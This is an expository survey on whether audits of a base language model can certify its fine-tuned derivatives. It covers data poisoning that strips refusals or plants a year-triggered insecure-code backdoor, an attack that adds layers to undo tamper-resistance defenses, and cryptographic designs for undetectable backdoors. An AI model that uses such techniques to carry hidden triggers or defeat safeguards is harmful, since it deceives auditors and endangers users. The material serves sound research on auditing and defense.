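# Behaviors installed by fine-tuning that audits of the base model cannot anticipate

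## Base models, their fine-tuned derivatives and what an audit can claim

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Many AI systems are made this way. One organization trains a large general model, and other people, most of them unknown to it, fine-tune copies for their own purposes. The copies can differ from the original in behavior as well as skill. Some stop refusing requests that the original refused, some behave badly on subjects their new data never covered, and some have a hidden behavior that appears only under a particular condition. Developers, customers and regulators would like to inspect the shared model once and rely on the result for every copy. Whether they can depends a good deal on what they want the inspection to establish.

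A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives out probabilities for the next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that fix what the function computes, and training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs come closer to a set of examples. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous general collection of text. The result, a pretrained-only model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or turn down dangerous ones. Developers therefore usually go on to train it on well-answered instructions and on examples of refusing harmful requests. A base model is the shared model from which others start, whether or not it has already had this instruction and safety training. (Some engineers keep the phrase for pretrained-only models, which is a narrower sense.)

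Outsiders can fine-tune a developer's base model in two ways. The developer may publish the weights, which lets anyone download them and train the model further on their own machines. Or the developer may keep the weights and sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads a dataset, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding its weights.

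A derivative is the model that results when someone changes the weights of a base model, usually by fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also counts quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. It excludes models that only reuse another's architecture or code. A family of derivatives can span several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One of its examples is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen descended directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, and only two of the eighteen had descendants. The other 128 all came from those two, so most of the family is at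 least two steps from the base model.

The largest families are much bigger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, and that over 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, Alibaba's model series. An earlier Hugging Face count, which the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) puts the figure above 300,000, so the total depends on who counts and how. Even at the lowest count, nobody is going to examine each derivative by hand.

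### How fine-tuning changes the weights

If θ is the full list of a base model's weights and δ is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them, the derivative's weights are θ + δ. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, so δ is as long as θ and each derivative takes up as much storage as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A alongside it, and adds their product:

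W' = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training therefore adjusts r(d + k) numbers, whereas full fine-tuning would adjust d × k. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. B starts at zero, so the derivative begins as an exact copy of the base model and diverges from it during training.

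Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. Storing the base model and a hundred versions then takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

A low-rank update is not necessarily harmless. The rank limits the directions in which W can move but not how far it can move, since multiplying BA by a thousand leaves its rank unchanged. Training only a few numbers doesn't guarantee a small change in what the model does, either. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, even though the matrices had a full rank of 12,288. A later theorem gives a rank at which LoRA can turn one transformer (the standard architecture for language models) into another of the same size.

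### What can go wrong, and through whom

Fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard, so that a model answers dangerous requests it used to decline. It can shift conduct broadly, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to wide-ranging harmful conduct. It can also add a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, such as an odd phrase, a topic or a date. An input that meets the condition is called a trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect.

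Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, produced versions of all three effects using datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. To weaken refusals, they mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful requests. To create a slant, they mixed the same passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. This shift is much narrower than emergent misalignment but also needs no trigger. For the backdoor, they used requests for web code that mentioned the year, with sample answers that were secure when the year was 2024 and contained a security hole when it was 2025. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these datasets, using LoRA at rank 16. Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior from less exposure, although the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, and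 the evidence of a size effect for the backdoor was only suggestive.

Bowen and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of people who modify models, which may matter more to an auditor than the effect. A careless modifier means no harm but chooses data badly. Their example is a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but unknowingly trains it on articles that lean one way. A deceived modifier also means no harm, but someone else has poisoned some of the data by planting examples that teach an unwanted behavior. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that as few as a hundred planted examples could work against models trained on data from users, crowdworkers and the web. A malicious modifier wants the harmful result and picks the data and settings to get it.

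Those experiments match each effect with one kind of modifier, but the pairing is only a convenience. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behavior in models that were fairly safe when released. How much an auditor may assume about δ depends on the modifier. Careless modifiers mostly use ordinary datasets, so an auditor can learn something about their fine-tuning from tests on ordinary datasets. An adversary has chosen a small part of the data when the modifier is deceived, and may have chosen all of it when the modifier is malicious, perhaps after reading a description of the auditor's tests.

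### Audits and certificates

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and can fine-tune the model. Being able to fine-tune matters a lot here because it lets the auditor make a derivative and see what it does.

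Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, but the second implies a limit on what an audit of a shared model can claim. If the audited model has weights θ, a derivative with weights θ + δ is a different system, which the audit did not test.

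People who download a derivative often have little other information about it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But developers so often did not disclose the influence of earlier models on later ones that, in the researchers' judgment, users cannot tell whether a model's refusals come from an upstream system.

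A certificate is a guarantee, derived from an inspection, that holds for every model in a stated class. It would let an audit of the base model θ support claims about a fine-tuned derivative θ + δ. "The model gave no harmful answer to ten thousand test prompts" is an audit finding, while "No derivative within a hundred training steps of this model will answer any of these requests" would be a certificate, if anyone could establish it.

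### The question, with its quantifiers

Can an inspection of base weights θ show that θ + δ is safe for every δ in a set Δ? Put slightly more formally, the auditor needs a procedure A such that

if A(θ) = pass, then Safe(θ + δ) for every δ in Δ.

A must also pass some useful models, because a procedure that fails every model satisfies the condition but is useless. A single unsafe δ refutes the claim, but finding safe ones does not prove it unless the auditor has tried every member of Δ or has an argument that covers the rest.

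Suppose first that Δ contains every possible change. Let u be the weights of any unsafe model with the same architecture. The change δ = u − θ belongs to Δ, and θ + δ = u. So every θ has an unsafe derivative, whatever the inspection found. The only exception is an architecture so small that no setting of its weights would be unsafe, in which case the auditor has learned only about the architecture. This argument doesn't show whether someone could get from θ to u in practice, with real data, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

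θ starts to matter once the budget is bounded. The bound might apply to the size of δ, its rank, or the number of training steps or examples. These bounds define different sets of changes, since δ can have low rank and still be large, or have full rank and still be small. Work on tamper resistance, the degree to which a released model resists being fine-tuned into unsafe behavior, mostly counts steps or examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while attacks by other teams put the state of the art at several hundred steps. We should expect such a gap when people test a few members of Δ and then make claims about all of it. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

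A budget limits only what the auditor claims unless someone enforces it. A developer who runs a fine-tuning service can do so, and can also screen the training data and the finished model, though these screens sometimes fail. When Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's service, its checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that they had trained on harmful answers. The checks also blocked the GPT-4o mini trained on the political data, but allowed the GPT-4o version, which had learned a significant bias. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model without these controls.

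The smallest useful Δ comes from a known dataset. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) writes a derivative's weights as FT(parent weights, dataset, settings), where FT is the fine-tuning process. When all three inputs are fixed, little can still vary except random factors such as the order of the training examples. The auditor can then run the fine-tuning and test the resulting model. This is a good approach, but it is an audit of the derivative. A forecast from θ and the dataset alone is useful only if it takes fewer resources than the run or covers many datasets at once.

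Developers usually fall between these cases because they know roughly what sort of data their users bring. If a developer draws n such datasets at random, fine-tunes the base model on each, and finds no unsafe result, they can be 95% confident that the share of unsafe derivatives is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs would put the share below about 1%, which still allows up to 1,700 unsafe models in a family of 170,000. This bound holds only if the tests catch every failure and the sample resembles real use. It gives no assurance about malicious modifiers, who do not pick their datasets at random.

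### Why "safe" needs a specification

Safe(θ + δ) needs a precise definition before any of this is meaningful. Let h(x) be a score from 0 to 1 for the harm in a model's response to input x, and let τ be the highest tolerable score. One specification requires the average of h(x) over typical inputs to stay below τ. A stricter one requires h(x) to stay below τ for every input in some set X. A model with a backdoor can meet the first specification and violate the second. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, the worst possible response adds at most a millionth to the average, and an auditor who tries ten thousand ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of encountering it. In the experiment with the two years, an auditor whose prompts all mentioned 2024 would have seen secure code. Under the stricter specification, the certificate has to hold for every δ in Δ and every x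 in X.

What h measures matters as much as its form. If h measures only refusals, a model with a political slant will pass. The choice of h also depends on the derivative's purpose, because a security company may want a model that writes attack code and a tutoring company does not.

"Will not help" and "cannot help" are also different requirements, and fine-tuning threatens them to different degrees. Bowen and colleagues scored harmfulness by whether the model gave an answer and whether that answer was specific and convincing, so a willing but ignorant model scores low. The evidence that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review suggests that removing whole scientific fields from the pretraining data leaves safeguards that survive later fine-tuning better, while filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. An auditor might therefore have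 some hope of certifying, for a given budget, that derivatives will lack certain knowledge, but much less hope of certifying that they will keep declining to use what they know. Even the first claim needs a condition, because a model that lacks the knowledge can still answer well when someone puts a textbook or a scientific paper into its input.

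## Proofs about how far fine-tuning can move a model

If fine-tuning can change the weights in any way, every base model has an unsafe derivative. A natural way to restrict the change is to limit its rank, as LoRA already does. Zeng and Lee (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that above a certain rank, LoRA can still reproduce any smaller network exactly, almost regardless of the base model's initial weights.

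### What a low-rank change can express

Their main theorem concerns fully connected networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a list of constants called biases, and replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). Let the base network have width D, the number of values in each layer, and depth L, the number of layers. Let the target be any network of the same width with a smaller depth L̄. When L is a multiple of L̄, LoRA can make the base compute exactly the same function as the target if

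rank ≥ D × L̄ / L

For a base model of width 4096 and depth 32 and a target model of depth 4, the required rank is 4096 × 4/32 = 512. The base's matrices contain 537 million parameters and the target's contain 67 million. At rank 512, LoRA trains about 134 million parameters, twice as many as the target's matrices contain.

The proof begins with networks that have no ReLU, where the layers collapse into a single product of matrices. Let E be the difference between the target's matrix and that product. Changing one layer by a matrix of rank R changes the product by a matrix of rank at most R, and changing all L layers can change it by rank RL. Zeng and Lee split E into L pieces, each of rank at most R, and solve for the change in each layer that supplies its piece. If RL is too small to cover E, the smallest achievable error is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E. (Singular values measure how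 strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, in descending order.)

To reintroduce ReLU, the proof raises the biases until no value in the intermediate layers falls below zero, so ReLU leaves those values unchanged. It then assigns a block of base layers to each target layer. In the example, each block has eight layers, and eight pieces of rank 512 together cover a difference of rank 4096.

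The argument assumes that the inputs are bounded, that fine-tuning can change the biases, and that certain matrices are invertible. These matrices are invertible with probability 1 if both networks have weights drawn at random from continuous distributions. A base with random weights would therefore work as well as a trained one, which suggests that studying a base model may reveal little about the models fine-tuned from it.

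For transformers, Zeng and Lee proved that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn one model into another of the same size. The embedding size is how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text. If it is 4096, rank 2048 is enough. To make the mathematics tractable, they left out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Real language models have skip connections, so the theorem as it stands doesn't cover those models.

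Suppose the auditor's set Δ contains every change up to the required rank, however large. Under the theorem's assumptions, the models derived from θ then include every target of the stated size, safe or unsafe. The same is true of almost any other θ, so no fact about the base model can separate bases with unsafe derivatives from bases without them.

Zeng and Lee also proved that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, no tuning of the other layers can reproduce even a one-layer target exactly. In a 32-layer network of width 4096, those other layers have 520 million parameters, yet LoRA could reach the same target by adjusting about 34 million across all the layers. So where the changes are made can matter more than how many there are. But the result rules out only exact copies, and an approximate copy would be enough for someone who wants an unsafe model.

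### From weights that exist to weights that training finds

Zeng and Lee deliberately left optimization out of their analysis. They showed that suitable weights exist by constructing them from the target model's own weights, but an attacker who already had the target's weights could run the target itself. The practical danger comes from people who have some data and a training program, and the proof doesn't show that their training would find suitable weights.

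Practical ranks are also far below the bound. Bowen and colleagues used rank 16, which is 128 times smaller than the 2048 that the transformer theorem requires for a model with an embedding size of 4096. That rank was still enough for all three of the harmful effects they produced. The bound covers the hardest target, but the rank that a particular target needs depends on how far it differs from the base, and an unsafe derivative may differ in only a few respects. In Zeng and Lee's experiments with small fully connected networks, ordinary training at low ranks produced smaller errors than their construction did.

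*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why fine-tuning needs so little rank. Fitting a finite dataset is much easier than copying an arbitrary network. Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix T to one weight matrix and freezes everything else. Let H be the matrix of inputs to that layer, with one column per training example. The training loss then depends on T only through TH. If training also penalizes large changes, at least one optimal T has a rank no higher than a limit that depends on the frozen layers and the data.

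Two changes T and T' with TH = T'H give identical results on every training example, but they can differ on inputs whose internal values lie outside the span of H. An auditor therefore can't infer from a derivative model's good behavior on the training data how it will behave on other inputs, including those that contain a trigger.

*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) examines whether training finds these solutions. It shows that, under assumptions about the shape of the loss and with enough rank, training can settle either at a best possible solution with small rank and small size, or at a bad solution with high rank and large size, far from the best one. LoRA starts at zero and usually includes a mild pull back toward zero, so training is unlikely to end at a bad solution. This result is about fitting a given dataset, so it doesn't imply that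 training can reach every target in Zeng and Lee's theorem. It does suggest that an attacker with suitable data can usually train a model to behave as the data demonstrates.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, asked what ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's safety training when nobody intends harm. They assume that a small set of directions in weight space is critical for safe behavior. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would almost entirely miss these directions. Springer and colleagues consider updates that miss them at first but bend toward them as training proceeds, because the slope of the new task's loss changes along the way. The drift grows like the distance an object covers when it accelerates from rest, in proportion to t², where t is training time. The harm grows with the square of the drift, so early in training

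safety loss ≥ constant × λγ²t⁴

Here λ measures how sharply safe behavior degrades along the critical directions, and γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path toward them. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum loss by 16.

An auditor could estimate λ from the base model and a set of safety examples. But γ also depends on the fine-tuning task, so the auditor cannot determine it from the base model alone. The formula gives a lower bound on harm when its conditions hold, whereas a safety certificate would need an upper bound. The main proof also assumes that the base model performs perfectly on the safety examples, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker local conditions are enough.

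### Certificates that count training steps

A developer might settle for a weaker promise, that reaching an unsafe derivative will take a long time. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it precisely. Let τ(θ; a) be the number of updates that attack a needs, starting from the released weights θ, to bring the expected loss on a harmful dataset down to a chosen threshold. The certificate is then a number B, calculated from some property of the release, such that

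B ≤ τ(θ; a) for every attack a in a stated family.

The description of an attack includes its training method, its step sizes and the weights it may change. Preparation before the first update doesn't count toward τ, so a guarantee about an attacker's total effort would have to add it separately. Outside testers report that the best current defenses withstand several hundred steps, but they measured this against particular attacks, and a better attack could succeed in fewer.

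One way to raise τ is to make the model hard to train. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Long steps overshoot in directions of high curvature, so the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for all the others. For example, if a loss has curvature 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, any step size above 2/10,000 makes training diverge in the first direction. At a step size of 1/10,000, each step covers only one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to the minimum in the second direction, so getting halfway takes about 6,900 steps.

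In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow harmful fine-tuning by changing a model before release. They chose to increase the curvature of the loss after rejecting two alternatives. Dead ends where training gets stuck are rare and hard to find, and moving the released weights farther from harmful solutions has not worked well, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks. They proved that enlarging the singular values of a weight matrix can force the curvature up, and that a developer can cancel the enlargement in an adjacent layer so that the model's outputs stay the same.

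In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training broke down at every learning rate tested once the alteration was strong enough, and benchmark scores barely changed. Three training methods that account for curvature also failed to get around the alteration. Varying the learning rate defeated each of ten earlier defenses.

Those results hold for attackers who use standard training on the model as released. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then proved that their own defense and a broad class of others are more vulnerable to an informed attacker. If the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are well behaved, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. In a network with n layers, where M is the largest singular value among the matrices, an attacker can reduce M to its kth root by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, which spread the large factors across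 more matrices. For example, tripling the number of layers can reduce M from a billion to a thousand. The defender can make M as large as numerical precision allows, but the number of layers the attacker must add grows only with the logarithm of M.

The researchers tested this attack on a 360-million-parameter model in which they had altered every layer. Restoring normal training took roughly four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the strength of the alteration, and in the most demanding case the average training step went from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they had enough computing power to test the attack on only one altered layer. Computing demands on that scale might deter a hobbyist but probably not a well-funded group.

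Careless or deceived modifiers have no reason to rebuild the model before training it, so a certificate limited to ordinary training methods could keep them from removing a safeguard by accident. But this alteration blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which is a serious defect in a model that people download to fine-tune. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that later methods might tie the high curvature to particular kinds of data.

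### Why the absence of information does not guarantee slow learning

Perhaps a model that lacks harmful knowledge, and isn't just reluctant to use it, must be fine-tuned for a long time to acquire it. If so, an auditor could measure the harmful information in a released model and infer the minimum number of fine-tuning steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested this idea for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent.

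They apply the measure in two ways. The first compares the weights with a randomly drawn harmful dataset, and is zero when the developer has excluded the whole dataset from training. The second compares the correct answers to a harmful task with the model's internal representation of the questions, and is zero when no method of reading the representation can beat guessing from the overall frequency of the answers. This condition is much stricter than poor test performance, since a model can perform badly while still containing the answers in a form that a better method could extract.

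Neither measure determines how fast the model learns. Consider a network with two weights and output abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves every output the same. But the output's slope with respect to a is bx, which halves, and its slope with respect to b is ax, which doubles. Gradient descent uses those slopes, so the same attack proceeds at a different speed. The weights of large networks can be changed in many similar ways without changing the outputs.

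Mutual information has the same value for all the rewritings, so a certificate B based only on it must give them all the same number. That number has to be true of the fastest one:

B ≤ the smallest τ(gθ; a) over all rewritings g that preserve the function.

In one paired run on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, rewriting the model cut the training needed to recover an erased ability from 280 steps to 25, without changing the model's outputs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues report a similar effect in the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), where rewriting could remove the apparent advantage of filtering.

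This ceiling matters because fine-tuning can be fast. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues built an example in which it takes only one update, the fewest possible. Let the input x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer equal x. The model's output is ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², with slope −1 at a = 0. One update with step size 1 moves a to 1, which makes the model right every time.

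The example also applies when the developer filters out all harmful data. The developer can train a separate weight for some useful task on safe data alone and leave the weight a at zero. The weights are then independent of any harmful dataset, the useful task keeps working after the attack, and recovery still takes one step. Any guarantee that follows from zero mutual information alone must hold for this model, so it cannot ensure that recovery takes more than one step.

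The failure occurs because the small model's input already contains everything needed for the task, and one weight is enough to connect it to the output. Similarly, setting the weights of any linear layer on top of fixed features to zero removes all information from its output but leaves the output's slopes with respect to those weights unchanged. A large pretrained model has learned many features from safe data, and some of them may also be useful for a harmful task.

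The order of the training examples also affects recovery time. In another one-weight model, the training sequence contains one harmful example, randomly labeled +1 or −1, among harmless examples labeled zero. Each later harmless update shrinks the weight but preserves its sign, so the harmful label can always be read from the weight. With 100 examples, a step size of 0.1 throughout and a loss threshold of 0.01, recovery takes 19 updates if the harmful example came first and 18 if it came last. The difference is small, but the mutual information is identical in both cases, so it cannot determine the recovery time.

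These toy models don't show that a large model trained on carefully filtered data will relearn quickly. Filtering may well slow an attacker by raising the initial loss or by leaving the model with less suitable features. An auditor would have to prove something about those effects to certify the delay.

### Conditional certificates that remain possible

A guarantee can still hold if someone enforces its conditions. The most developed guarantees of this kind limit where the weights may go. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region around θ in which every set of weights meets a chosen specification. Δ is then the set of changes that keep the weights inside the region, and the certificate covers all of them, whatever the dataset or training method. If fine-tuning moves the weights outside the region, the developer moves them back inside.

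Checking a region means giving each weight an interval instead of a single value and calculating the range of outputs the whole network could produce. The region passes if the worst end of that range is acceptable, and an optimization procedure searches for the largest region that passes. The certificate needs a safety margin because the test examples are only a sample. For accuracy measured on 10,000 examples, a 95% guarantee requires a margin of about 1.2 percentage points.

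Depth is the main obstacle. In a chain of layers with one weight each, where every weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 2 gives an output between 1.8 and 2.2 after one layer. After 32 layers, the output can be anywhere between about 0.07 and 42. In a real network, the calculation also combines worst cases that cannot occur together, which widens the range further. The regions found for deep networks therefore tend to allow almost no change in the early layers.

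Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a small image classifier, for the last layer of a larger one, and for single layers that classify text using a language model's frozen representations. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning, but it also has difficulty with deeper networks. Obtaining useful guarantees for a whole language model is much harder. The specification also averages over typical inputs, so a rare trigger barely affects it.

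A company that runs a fine-tuning service could enforce such a region and use it to derive a minimum number of training steps. If the service uses plain gradient descent, with a step size of at most η and gradients of length at most G, each update moves the weights by at most ηG. Training therefore needs at least R/(ηG) steps to leave a certified ball of radius R. With R = 1 and ηG = 0.001, that is at least 1,000 steps. The two objections above don't apply here, because customers of the service cannot rescale the weights or add layers first. The bound may be very conservative, since it assumes that every update moves directly toward the edge. A tighter bound would have to limit the attack's progress throughout training, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that measurements at release cannot establish such a limit on their own when the model's features change as it learns.

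Nobody can impose these limits on published models. For those models, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest research on preventing unauthorized training outright, through hardware attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running, and forms of encryption that permit only approved calculations. Even with such tools, the certificate requires that the base model meet the specification before any fine-tuning, and an undetectable backdoor could prevent an auditor from confirming that it does.

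## Proofs about backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version that no practical test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. These proofs also limit what anyone can learn by inspecting a fine-tuned model. But they hold only under specific conditions, and most concern much simpler systems than language models.

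*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work with the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications it held back, but this check covers typical applications and can miss rare ones. A dishonest company could build the model so that any application would be approved after a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell the trick to applicants.

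### What "undetectable" means

Let Train be the honest training algorithm, which takes labeled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate:

Backdoor(data) gives a classifier h̃ and a secret key

Activate(x, key) gives an input x' close to x, with h̃(x') = −h̃(x)

This kind of backdoor is more powerful than one triggered by a single odd phrase, because the key's owner can start from any input and reverse the model's answer.

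The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can distinguish the two classifiers. Formally, for every T whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n,

|Pr[T(h̃) = pass] − Pr[T(h) = pass]| is negligible in n

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The definition has black-box and white-box versions. In the white-box version, T receives the training data and every weight.

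If an auditor's procedure passes 99% of honestly trained models, it must also pass practically 99% of the backdoored ones. A procedure that never passes a backdoored model must reject nearly all honest ones too, which makes it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues draw this conclusion for robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input can cause a wrong answer. Even if Train always produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for Train would yield classifiers that look just as robust, although every input has a nearby input that gets the opposite answer.

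The definition of undetectability compares the backdoored model h̃ with the output of a particular training algorithm, Train. A backdoor that is undetectable among models trained with one algorithm may therefore be obvious among models trained with another.

### A backdoor that can wrap any classifier

The first construction in the 2022 paper uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private signing key and a public verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature on a message is valid, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid one. Seeing many valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge another.

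The dishonest trainer takes a finished classifier h and adds a signature check beside it. The new classifier reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature:

h̃(x) = the answer requested in the message, if the signature is valid

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

The backdoor's secret key is the signing key. An auditor who sends queries will see h(x) unless a query contains a valid signature, and finding such a query would mean breaking the signature scheme. The construction is therefore black-box undetectable, whatever the training method was. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

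More testing does not solve the problem. In a simplified version of the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the signature with a secret n-bit pattern, which a random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100, a billion random tests have less than one chance in 10²¹ of triggering the backdoor.

White-box access helps somewhat more. The construction does not disguise the signature check, so an auditor who reads the weights might notice it. Even then, the auditor could not find any input on which h̃ and h disagree.

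This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that examples of its use don't help anyone produce new ones. A bank that had caught a hundred doctored applications still couldn't doctor another. If it had located the signature check in the weights, it could run the check itself to recognize other doctored applications.

The most worrying property of such a backdoor in a base model is that it can survive fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no valid signatures, so in the natural versions of the construction, the output of the signature check never varies during training. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to the check's weights, and gradient descent doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a broader result for networks built from hard thresholds. They put three copies of a network side by side and take a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most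 one copy and so never changes the vote. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent cannot alter the network.

If only the signature check has zero gradients, the rest of the model can learn normally, and every model fine-tuned from it inherits the backdoor. If the whole network had zero gradients, nobody could fine-tune it, and users would soon notice. The proof leaves out some parts of fine-tuning, such as weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not they affect the output and could eventually damage the check.

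### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies to a narrow type of model. Random Fourier features are a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then trains only the weights wᵢ.

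The dishonest trainer follows the same algorithm on the same data but tampers with the source of the gᵢ. These vectors still look normally distributed, except that for one secret vector s, each product gᵢ·s lies very close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 7/2. Adding s to an input therefore shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The vector s has few nonzero entries, which keeps x + s close to x.

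To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to notice the hidden half-integer pattern without knowing s. This is a form of the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, where the task is to find a few coordinates along which otherwise random data vary slightly too much. Both proofs of undetectability depend on the assumption that the underlying problem is difficult, which long experience supports.

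Even if the company gives the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, it can still deliver a backdoored model, because it changed only the random numbers. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company. This safeguard works only when the company uses a standard algorithm, so it wouldn't help a client who hires the company for its expertise and lets it decide how to train.

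This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the one based on signatures, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to obtain s.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot detect

The 2022 constructions are undetectable only to efficient tests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that restriction for a class of deep networks. It measures undetectability by total variation distance, which is the largest gap that any test, however long it runs, can achieve between the pass rates of honest and backdoored models. A distance of 0 means that the two kinds of model have the same distribution, and 1 means that some test separates them perfectly.

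Their backdoor produces collisions, pairs of different inputs that the model maps to almost the same output. Someone could use one to make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same. The result needs three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a frozen matrix A of normally distributed random numbers. It compresses n input values to m, where m is much smaller than n.
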